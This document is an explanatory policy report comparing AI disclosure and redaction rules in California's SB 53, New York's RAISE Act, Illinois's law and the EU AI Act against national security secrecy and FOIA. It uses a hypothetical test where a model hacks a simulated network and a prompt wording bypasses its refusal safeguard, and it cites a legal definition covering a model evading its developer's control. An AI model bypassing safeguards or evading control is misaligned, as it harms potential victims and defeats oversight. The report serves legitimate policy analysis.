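# Public AI Disclosure Laws and National Security Secrecy

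## Who is told what about frontier AI

AI disclosure laws, such as those in California and the European Union, require companies that build the most capable AI systems to publish information about those systems or report it to a public authority. For national security reasons, governments also restrict information whose release could help a foreign power, and this may include some of what developers know about their own systems. Most disputes between disclosure and secrecy are about whether a particular reader should have a particular piece of information.

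### Models and the documents that describe them

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data so that it can handle many kinds of task, from translation to programming. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, uses the term "frontier model" for the most capable foundation models at a given time. The models that qualify change quickly, and newer ones have long since overtaken the report's March 2025 examples, which included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3.

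Training has two main stages: pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text, and reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Both stages add to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model. Legislators like this number because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, but can hardly do the same for the model's abilities. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite thresholds of 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in a US export rule of the time. California's disclosure law, *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), known as SB 53, also sets its threshold at 10^26 and counts later rounds of training toward the total.

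Compute is a worse guide to ability than it used to be. When the EU drafted its act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of total training compute, and more pretraining reliably produced a stronger model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes how newer methods, such as training on data that other models generate, add ability in ways that the legal compute counts often miss. In December 2026 Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it had released that year, some of them at the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. On a literal reading, SB 53's definition of a "frontier model" excludes these models, including those at the frontier in the ordinary sense.

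Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. Some developers publish their weights, while others guard them closely. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University that studies security and emerging technology, warns that the Chinese government could quickly adapt stolen American weights for its own purposes. CSET adds that weights are hard to protect against a state because the same models must serve many users whom the developer has no reason to trust.

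Developers describe how they handle danger in two kinds of document. A safety framework covers the whole company and sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company tests for them, what safeguards follow, how it secures unreleased weights and who reviews release decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. A system card covers one model and is published when the model is released. It typically describes the model's abilities and intended uses, the developer's tests and their results, and the role of outside evaluators. Both kinds of document began as voluntary, and SB 53 made much of their content compulsory for large developers. However, the law requires only summaries of test results, so a developer can fully comply without disclosing the underlying logs.

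### Four audiences for one test result

Information about a model can stay with the developer or go to cleared officials (people the government has vetted to see classified material), a civilian regulator, or the public. The choice would matter a lot if, for example, a developer tested an unreleased model and found that it broke into a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts. The testers might also find that one wording of the request gets past the safeguard that should have made the model refuse.

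At first, only the developer knows about the problem. It can retrain the model, strengthen the safeguard, postpone the release or release it anyway, and nobody outside the company can tell which it chose, or even that it had a decision to make.

Cleared officials could compare the result with what they know about foreign hacking tools and weak points in government networks, and start repairs before the model goes on sale. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, provides for a similar arrangement, in which a classified process measures the hacking ability of AI models and developers receive the results "as appropriate". Under that wording, the government may learn something about a model that its maker does not know. The public learns even less, since the White House would not disclose the contents of the accompanying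 testing framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

A civilian regulator could use the seven-out-of-ten figure in other ways. It could compare the figure with the danger threshold in the developer's own safety framework, ask why the release is going ahead, and check whether the published summary describes the test honestly. It could also compare the figure with other companies' results, which no single developer can do. These uses require a capable regulator. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) says any government recipient should have strong information security, technical competence, the authority to act and independence, but concedes that governments still have to develop this combination. The regulator also needs a statutory right to the figure. California's Office of Emergency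 Services receives incident reports and summaries of certain risk assessments, which is much less than raw test results.

Publishing the test results informs everyone else. Hospitals can decide whether to give the model access to their systems, software companies can look for the vulnerabilities it exploited, and academics can try to repeat the test. Criminals also learn that the model could be useful to them, and how to bypass the safeguard if the developer publishes the exact wording that does so.

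The success rate and the wording therefore need separate treatment, although they come from the same test. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar distinction, arguing that developers can publish general facts about a model's risks without harming security but should first report a specific vulnerability to those who can repair it. Kolt and colleagues add recipients between the government and the public. Rival developers and independent experts would see information on risks and safeguards, while only the government would see details of how a company builds its models. A rival would receive reports only if it also contributed them. Kolt and colleagues admit that their categories overlap. A technique for making a model behave well is both a safety measure and valuable engineering, and it is unclear which rule should govern it.

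### Why publish, and why not

The case for disclosure starts from the fact that developers hold the evidence. They run the tests, keep the records and see the failures first. The US government often had its own view of earlier technologies because it paid for the work. CSET points out that the government lacks such a view of frontier AI, where private companies hold the critical information. A company that alone decides what to reveal has an obvious reason to withhold bad results. Bommasani and colleagues note that ExxonMobil's researchers modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. They also cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored major AI developers on what they make public. The average score was 31 percent for measures against risk and 15 percent for the effects of models once in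 use. Those scores are two years old, but at least one developer still accepts that outsiders lack information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* begins its argument for new public metrics by observing that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI companies.

However, a developer that publishes information cannot choose who reads it. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's pretraining loss curve, which records how well its successive models predict text. Kaplan notes that AI companies rarely share this kind of data. By the next morning in Beijing, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 had analyzed the charts in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), which identified three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November, and remarked on how far the newest had moved ahead.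 The article shows that the outlet read the release closely, but not that any rival gained from it. Still, a competitor that learns a result is achievable no longer has to wonder whether to pursue it, and an attacker who reads about an unrepaired weakness can exploit it. Publication also cannot be undone, whereas a developer can always release withheld information later.

Companies already act on this reasoning, mainly for commercial purposes. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, unusual access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk and a table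 of what was missing, but readers have to take much of the rest on trust.

Bommasani and colleagues think disclosure conflicts less with security and competition than it seems to, because companies are so far from full openness that they could publish much more with little harm to either. This argument is persuasive for general facts about risk and for anything competitors already know, but it is weak for the exact wording that defeats a safeguard.

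### Trade secrets, confidential records and classified information

People call all sorts of information about AI "sensitive". In law the word covers at least three different situations.

A trade secret, such as a recipe for mixing training data, belongs to a company. No official has to approve it, and the company may share it under contract or publish it whenever it likes.

Information becomes a confidential government record when a company gives it to an authority that must keep it from the public. SB 53, for instance, exempts critical safety incident reports from California's public records law. Officials do not need a security clearance to read these reports, and the state may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

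Classified information is a matter for the federal executive, and the main rules are in Executive Order 13526. The Department of Justice, in its guide to the Freedom of Information Act, lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. An official with original classification authority makes the decision.
2. The US government owns or controls the information, or produced it or had it produced.
3. The information belongs to one of the categories in the order, such as military plans, intelligence methods or cryptology.
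4. The official determines that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The condition on government ownership or control matters for AI because private companies do most of the work with their own money. Under this order, an official cannot classify a developer's test result merely because it is alarming. If the National Security Agency runs the same test and gets the same result, the government has produced the information, so its result meets this condition.

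### What the Freedom of Information Act opens and what it leaves shut

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies. It doesn't cover a company's own files, so requesters can't use it to get test results that never leave the developer. An agency must release a requested record it holds unless an exemption or exclusion applies. *FOIA Exemptions & Exclusions*, a summary by CSOSA, the federal agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., lists nine exemptions, plus three special exclusions for law enforcement records. Three of the exemptions are most relevant to AI.

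Exemption 1 covers information that an agency has classified through the proper procedure. The Department of Justice notes that it does not cover information the agency could have classified but did not. Judges are otherwise lenient and require a reasonable expectation of harm rather than proof, because any forecast of damage to national security is partly speculative.

Exemption 3 lets agencies withhold material that other federal statutes keep secret. Such a statute must either leave the agency no discretion to release the material or specify criteria or types of material for withholding. According to the Department of Justice, a statute passed after October 28, 2009 must also cite the exemption explicitly. A court refused to accept a 2014 law on federal information security as a basis for withholding under the exemption because it lacked this citation. Any new federal AI reporting law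 would need the citation to qualify. State laws generally do not qualify, so if California forwarded an incident report to a federal agency, the state's own exemption would not protect it, and the agency would need another ground for refusing a request.

That ground would probably be Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtains from a "person", including a company or state government. Courts read "trade secret" narrowly here, as something tied directly to the process of making a product. In an airbag case that the Department of Justice cites, a federal appeals court held that an airbag's features and performance are not trade secrets. A hacking score also describes performance, so by analogy it would probably not be a trade secret either.

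The score could still qualify as confidential commercial information, which became easier in 2019 with the Supreme Court's decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Court rejected a 1974 test that often depended on whether release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. Information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is necessary. Raw test results that a developer never publishes and gives to the government under a promise of secrecy fit this description well.

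Exemption 4 may not protect the results of tests that the government runs itself. In 1969 a federal court in New York held that it did not cover data from hearing aid tests, because government staff had run the tests with government equipment and only the devices had come from outside. The agency therefore had not obtained the data from a person, as the exemption requires. A federal test of a company's AI model looks similar, although agencies can still withhold their own documents where these merely restate or build heavily on what a company told them. To withhold results that are truly the government's own, an agency would have to use classification, a secrecy statute or Exemption 5, which includes a limited privilege for commercial information that the government generates.

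Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under FOIA for documents on the White House's AI testing framework and received 132 pages in September 2026. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as "very partly" revealed. The administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

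## US state laws and their redaction clauses

The White House has kept its testing framework from the public, but three states have passed laws that require AI developers to publish information. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), and Illinois with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. All three let the developer decide which passages to remove from what it publishes, on grounds that include US national security.

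### Who SB 53 covers and what they must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its duties on large frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

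Nearly all of those duties concern "catastrophic risk", defined narrowly as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so a developer need not discuss what could go wrong when the armed forces lawfully use its model.

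A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework has to cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of models that the company uses internally. The developer must review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The legislature set no minimum standard for what developers promise in the framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, calls this a "very light-touch approach".

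The second public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework. Developers can meet the requirement with a system card that contains this information.

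Developers don't have to publish a transparency report for a model that stays inside the company or for one below the compute threshold. On a literal reading, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### What only the state receives

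Developers send two kinds of report to California's Office of Emergency Services. The first covers critical safety incidents, which a developer must report within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Although the law mentions national security often, its list of reportable incidents includes theft of a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the best American model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to tell California. An earlier version of the bill covered any unauthorized access to the weights, but the sponsors narrowed several categories to events that cause actual harm.

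The second kind of report summarizes any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its own models. Developers must submit these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must let only staff with a specific need to know see them. SB 53 lets state officials forward incident reports to other parts of government, but has no such provision for the internal-use summaries.

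California's public records law does not cover either kind of report. The state constitution requires the legislature to justify such limits on access, and the legislature said the reports could contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It did not mention foreign governments. From 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The annual report does not include the internal-use summaries.

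### How internal risk assessments left the public record

The legislature originally intended the public to read the internal-use assessments. The same committee's earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), for a July 16 hearing, describes a bill that required large developers to publish on their websites any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers could have redacted these documents under the same conditions that now apply to frameworks and transparency reports. Committee staff argued that the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release, and that publication would help officials, experts and the public prepare for them.

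The July amendments would have gone further, requiring large developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2030. The auditor would have had full access, and the Attorney General would have received a high-level summary. Developers would also have had to report the first time a model reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds.

The September 5 amendments removed the audits and replaced publication of the internal-use assessments with confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services. The committee's September analysis attributes all the changes to "opposition concerns" and gives no separate reason for the switch to confidential summaries. Staff still argued that serious risks may emerge before release, but now used this argument to justify telling the state rather than the public.

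The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet still objected. They wrote jointly that quarterly summaries were unnecessary and that the state would have to protect them from criminals and foreign adversaries. They also cited Bommasani and colleagues' advice to disclose specific vulnerabilities first to those who can fix them. That advice is a weak argument against the final bill because it is compatible with a confidential summary. The concern about protecting the summaries is more serious because a collection of them from every large developer would be an attractive target.

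Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that without a legal requirement, competition could put growing pressure on developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs.

### How the redaction clause works

The redaction clause applies to documents that a developer publishes to comply with SB 53's transparency duties. Suppose that a developer is about to release the model that broke into a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts. Its draft transparency report contains both the success rate and the exact wording that gets past the safeguard. To redact the wording, the developer would take four steps:

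1. It identifies a permitted ground. The grounds are the developer's trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, the national security of the United States, and compliance with federal or state law. Public safety clearly fits here.
2. It removes only what is "necessary" to protect that interest. A danger in the wording does not justify removing the success rate.
3. It describes the character and justification of the redaction in the published version. A note that one prompt is missing because it defeats a safeguard would probably be enough.
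4. It keeps the unredacted text for five years.

The third step requires the developer to explain a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This limit makes sense because an explanation can reveal the secret. But there is no minimum, so a developer that cites national security concerns, sincerely or not, could reduce the explanation to almost nothing.

The clause also permits redaction but does not require it. Even if a developer believes that a passage would help a foreign military, SB 53 lets the developer publish it unless another law forbids doing so. California therefore leaves both the amount of disclosure and the protection of national security to the developer's judgment.

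Classification requires an authorized official who can identify or describe the damage expected from disclosure, but a developer redacting information under SB 53 needs no such authority. The developer may also know little about what foreign intelligence services have already learned, so it might withhold something they have known for years or publish a detail they were missing.

A developer can often avoid using the redaction clause. SB 53 requires only a summary of the test results, and a developer can leave both the success rate and the wording out of a summary without marking a redaction, giving a reason or retaining a copy. The main limit is the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The July bill left less room for such omissions because it required the results themselves and a safety protocol written "in specific detail". The change to summaries may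 therefore protect sensitive information more than the redaction clause does, but it also makes it harder for readers to tell that something is missing.

The business groups wanted to go further. They argued that the state should not require any disclosure that would include trade secrets, cybersecurity information or other confidential material, instead of making developers justify redactions. This would save developers work and prevent some accidental leaks, but it would also remove the public's only notice that a developer has withheld something from a required document.

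The table of missing evidence in METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic illustrates how useful such a notice can be. SB 53's clause does not govern an evaluator's own report, but Anthropic's reason for the removals, that the evidence could help other developers, would fit the trade secret ground. A company worried about Chinese developers could also present this reason as a national security concern. METR saw the evidence before Anthropic removed it, whereas SB 53 does not require any outsider to read the full text.

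### Who checks a national security claim

SB 53 does not assign anyone to review redactions. The developer keeps the full text, and the law gives neither the Office of Emergency Services nor the Attorney General a specific right to ask for it. The Attorney General can sue over a violation and might obtain the text through the lawsuit or under general investigative powers, but would first need some reason to suspect a redacted passage without having read it.

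An employee could supply that reason. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law and they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority. An unnecessary redaction could be such a violation. The September amendments removed contractors from this new protection, so it does not cover the outside testers and auditors who may also have seen the full text.

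California's legislature had earlier approved a more direct check in SB 1047, a broader 2024 bill that would have given the public and the Attorney General redacted documents and let the Attorney General request unredacted copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, mainly objecting that it focused on the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were. SB 53 later left out the right to request unredacted copies.

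*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to disclose evidence about risk while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. This is a fair description of the law's aim, but the statute trusts companies to make redactions without ensuring that anyone verifies them.

A false claim that national security required a redaction could violate SB 53 in two ways. If the redaction was not necessary, the published document probably does not comply with the law. If the developer also misled readers about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own framework, it may have broken the ban on false statements. That ban excludes reasonable statements made in good faith, which would protect a developer that was honestly mistaken about national security. Either way, the maximum civil penalty is $1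 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers do not face this penalty, although the redaction rules apply to them too.

Developers have little legal reason to invent a national security danger, because much of what they want to hide will qualify as a trade secret, which is an equally valid ground for redaction and one they understand better. They are more likely to be tempted for reputational reasons, since protecting national security sounds more public-spirited than keeping information from competitors.

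### New York gave up access, and Illinois brought in auditors

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed had a stronger check on redactions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have let the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division request a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. The developer could have hidden a trade secret from the public but not from these officials. The bill allowed redactions for public safety and for information controlled by federal law, but it did not make national security a separate ground.

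Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, bringing the act close to California's law. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies SB 53's redaction clause almost word for word. The amendments added national security as a ground for redaction and dropped the officials' right to see the fuller version. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.

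Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks and transparency reports under the New York and California laws identical. This is nearly right, but New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires only a description of how they approach it. New York's new oversight office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can also share internal-use summaries with other government bodies. The office may consider further reporting rules, including one requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Because developers already publish their frameworks, such a rule would be most useful if it covered the unredacted versions.

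Illinois kept the same redaction clause. However, it goes further than California and New York by requiring an annual independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under it. The audit covers compliance with the whole section that contains the redaction clause, so an auditor should be able to judge whether a redaction was necessary.

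This audit is the best check in the three laws, but it has weaknesses. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although neither can have a financial interest in the other and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor needs access to expertise in frontier model safety but not in intelligence or defense, so it may be poorly equipped to dispute a national security claim. The developer can also require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and can forbid notes and copies.

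The developer then publishes the audit report with its own redactions and sends that version to the state. Officials can request access to the report, but that access is also subject to redactions. Under the Illinois act, a private auditor therefore reads passages that the Attorney General has no express right to see. The act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some of them, but no provision requires a developer to provide one.

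| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| Developer publishes | Safety framework, transparency report | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Confidential | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, employee reports | Incident reports, internal-use summaries | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, employee reports, unredacted audit material |
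| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other law | Same | Same |
| Outsiders with an express right to the unredacted text | None | None | Independent auditor |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule agreed with the state | Every three months, or a schedule agreed with the state |
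| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### When federal rules or contracts take priority

Federal law can override all three acts. SB 53 also exempts a developer from any duty that "strictly conflicts" with the terms of its contract with a federal entity, even if the contract has nothing to do with national security. A developer that agreed in such a contract to keep certain test results secret could argue that it no longer had to summarize them in its transparency report. New York and Illinois have no such exception, so a developer there would have to rely on the redaction clause or show that federal law overrides the state's.

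The states also differ on what happens if the federal government creates its own system for reporting incidents. California may let developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal rule instead of its own, even if that rule does not require reports to the state. California could then lose the incident reports it now receives. New York avoids this problem by requiring developers to send it copies when they report to federal authorities. Illinois will accept a federal rule as a substitute only if that rule also requires equivalent independent audits.

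## What the EU AI Act publishes and what it keeps confidential

Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), developers publish fairly little about their models, but the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission (the EU's executive), can see nearly everything. Under the American state laws, by contrast, the public can read a redacted document, and officials usually have no express right to the original. Many leading developers are American and must therefore give sensitive files to a foreign authority under the EU act, a problem that California's law does not raise.

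### Who receives what

The act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Developers have extra duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly those that rival the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall outside SB 53 but would be subject to the EU's extra duties.

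| Reader | What the reader receives | Article | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Summary of the content used for training | 53(1)(d) | All general-purpose models |
| The public | The Commission's list of models with systemic risk | 52(6) | Models with systemic risk |
| Companies that build on the model | Information on its abilities, limits and integration | 53(1)(b) | All, except open-source models without systemic risk |
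| AI Office, on request | Technical documentation | 53(1)(a) | All, except open-source models without systemic risk |
| AI Office, unprompted | Notice that a model has reached the threshold | 52(1) | Models with systemic risk |
| AI Office, unprompted | Reports of serious incidents | 55(1)(c) | Models with systemic risk |

The training summary mainly helps copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work. It contains little about what a model can do, so it has limited use for a hospital worried about hacking or a foreign intelligence service.

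Companies that build products on a model get a document with more detail than the public gets, including the model's architecture, although the developer can withhold trade secrets. A popular model has many such customers, and a hostile government could become one by setting up a company, so the developer can't count on the document staying secret.

The technical documentation covers much more, including the training method, the reasons for the main design choices, the origin and selection of the data, and the training compute. For models with systemic risk, it also covers test results and attempts to make the model misbehave. Under the transparency chapter of a code that the European Commission (2025) published, national regulators that need any of this information ask the AI Office, which requests it from the developer on their behalf.

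### What goes into a Model Report

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against intruders. It leaves the details to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign it must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

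The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is the part of the code for models with systemic risk. A developer that signs it sends the AI Office its full safety framework, plus a Model Report for each model. The report includes:

- the model's architecture, abilities, training method, expected uses and different versions;
- the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
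- the results of the risk assessment, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the safeguards and security measures;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why the developer used none.

For the model that broke into a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts, the Model Report would have to cover the test and its result. The random samples might include a transcript of a successful attack, and the AI Office could ask for more. The AI Office could therefore know more than California's government about a model built in San Francisco.

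*The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, says the developer must submit the report before placing the model on the market. The chapter also lets the developer submit the report up to 15 business days late if it acts in good faith and submits an interim report on time. The developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model, and the office may receive the report too late to influence the release.

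The public gets much less, because the chapter requires developers to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It sets no separate deadline for publishing them. A developer can skip the summary for a model that is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. Where a summary is necessary, it must describe the test results and safeguards in general terms. The developer may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards.

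These grounds would cover the wording that defeats a safeguard, and perhaps the success rate. Unlike SB 53's redaction clause, the chapter does not require developers to explain what they removed, so readers may not notice the omission. However, the AI Office can compare the summary with the full report. Europeans can also read whatever SB 53 makes developers publish, which partly compensates for the weaker European rule.

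Signatories must also report serious incidents. According to BCLP, the deadline is two days if a model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The chapter counts the theft of model weights as such a breach, whereas California requires a report of a theft only if it results in death or injury.

### How Article 78 protects the files

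Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the act to keep what they learn confidential. It protects trade secrets, including source code, and also national security interests and classified information. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must secure it against hackers and delete it once they no longer need it.

The act does not classify these files or require the officials who read them to hold security clearances.

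Members of the public can request documents from EU institutions under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's rough equivalent of FOIA. The Commission must refuse if release would harm public security or defense. It can also refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A developer that wants to keep a test result secret therefore has a stronger case if release would threaten security than if it would only hurt profits.

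Article 78 also lets the Commission and EU countries exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement with those regulators guarantees adequate confidentiality. An American regulator could in principle receive from the EU a file that no American law entitles it to see. The article doesn't require the developer's consent to these exchanges.

### A model sold to the public and to an army

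Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as to military and intelligence agencies. The act also leaves national security to the EU's member countries.

Suppose a developer sells a model to the public as a chatbot and to a European army for planning operations. The act still covers a system offered for both civilian and military purposes, according to recital 24 of its introductory text, which courts use to interpret the act (reprinted in the law firm VdA's *AI Act User Friendly Version*). The developer therefore still owes the AI Office its documentation, risk assessments and incident reports. The army's own use is excluded, so it doesn't have to tell the EU what it does with the model.

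The developer might then train a separate version on military documents and sell it only to the army. The act would exclude a planning system built on that version. It is less clear whether the model itself would be excluded, because Article 2(3) mentions only AI "systems", while the exclusions for scientific research mention systems and models. Read strictly, the act might still require a Model Report for a model that only an army can use. A court would probably reject that reading, since it would interfere with the national security powers that the same paragraph protects. If the developer later sold the army's version to a police force for ordinary criminal investigations, the exclusion would no longer apply, because law enforcement is not a military or national security purpose.

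The Model Report for the public version of the model could reveal something about the army's use, even when that use is excluded. Developers have to describe the model's versions and expected uses in the report, and an honest description might mention the army. The Safety and Security Chapter lets developers redact the report where national security laws that bind them require it. A secrecy clause in an ordinary sales contract would probably not justify redaction.

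### American files in Brussels

Companies have objected to the code mainly on commercial grounds. Google signed in July 2025, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that requirements that expose trade secrets could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

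The US government lobbied against the code in spring 2025, before the Commission published the final version. Vice President JD Vance had already complained in Paris that February about foreign governments pressuring American technology companies. These objections concerned regulation in general more than the risk of espionage.

The argument about espionage is stronger. The AI Office can collect detailed reports on every leading model sold in Europe, and hackers have stolen files from government systems before. The US government does not choose the officials who read these reports and would find it hard to investigate a leak in Brussels. A spy who obtained several of the reports could compare the developers' methods and weaknesses.

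The Commission has answered the political objection by insisting that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate business on its own territory. It answers the security objection mostly with legal safeguards. Article 78 limits what officials may request and keep, and the code provides for developers to submit reports through a secure channel. These rules should prevent careless disclosure, but a skilled foreign intelligence service could still break in. The Commission could reduce the danger further by reading the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, as Illinois allows its auditors to do, instead of keeping copies.

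European governments still have a good reason to want the files. A model built in California can help someone attack a hospital in Poland, and the Polish government can't get the evidence from a domestic developer of similar models. The AI Office can test models itself, but it would struggle to reproduce everything a developer learns during months of training.

This dependence gives the US government considerable power. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of AI laws, the government issued an export control directive on June 12, 2026 that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A directive like this could stop European officials from testing a model. If it kept the model off the EU market, the developer might not have to report to the AI Office either, even though a criminal with stolen access could still use the model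 against Europeans.

The code's allowance for national security redactions has a similar effect. If the US government classified the result of a hacking test, the developer would have to remove it from the Model Report, and the AI Office might not be able to tell how important it was. Without the allowance, though, a company could be forced to break either American secrecy law or its commitment to the EU. The act has no matching exception for formal information requests, so the code does not fully resolve this conflict.

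### Which duties the AI Office enforces in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

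The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments from July 8, did not postpone this enforcement. It delayed the act's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as certain biometric systems, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the product. The amendments also state that signing a code of practice does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies, although developers may still rely on a code that the EU has assessed as adequate.

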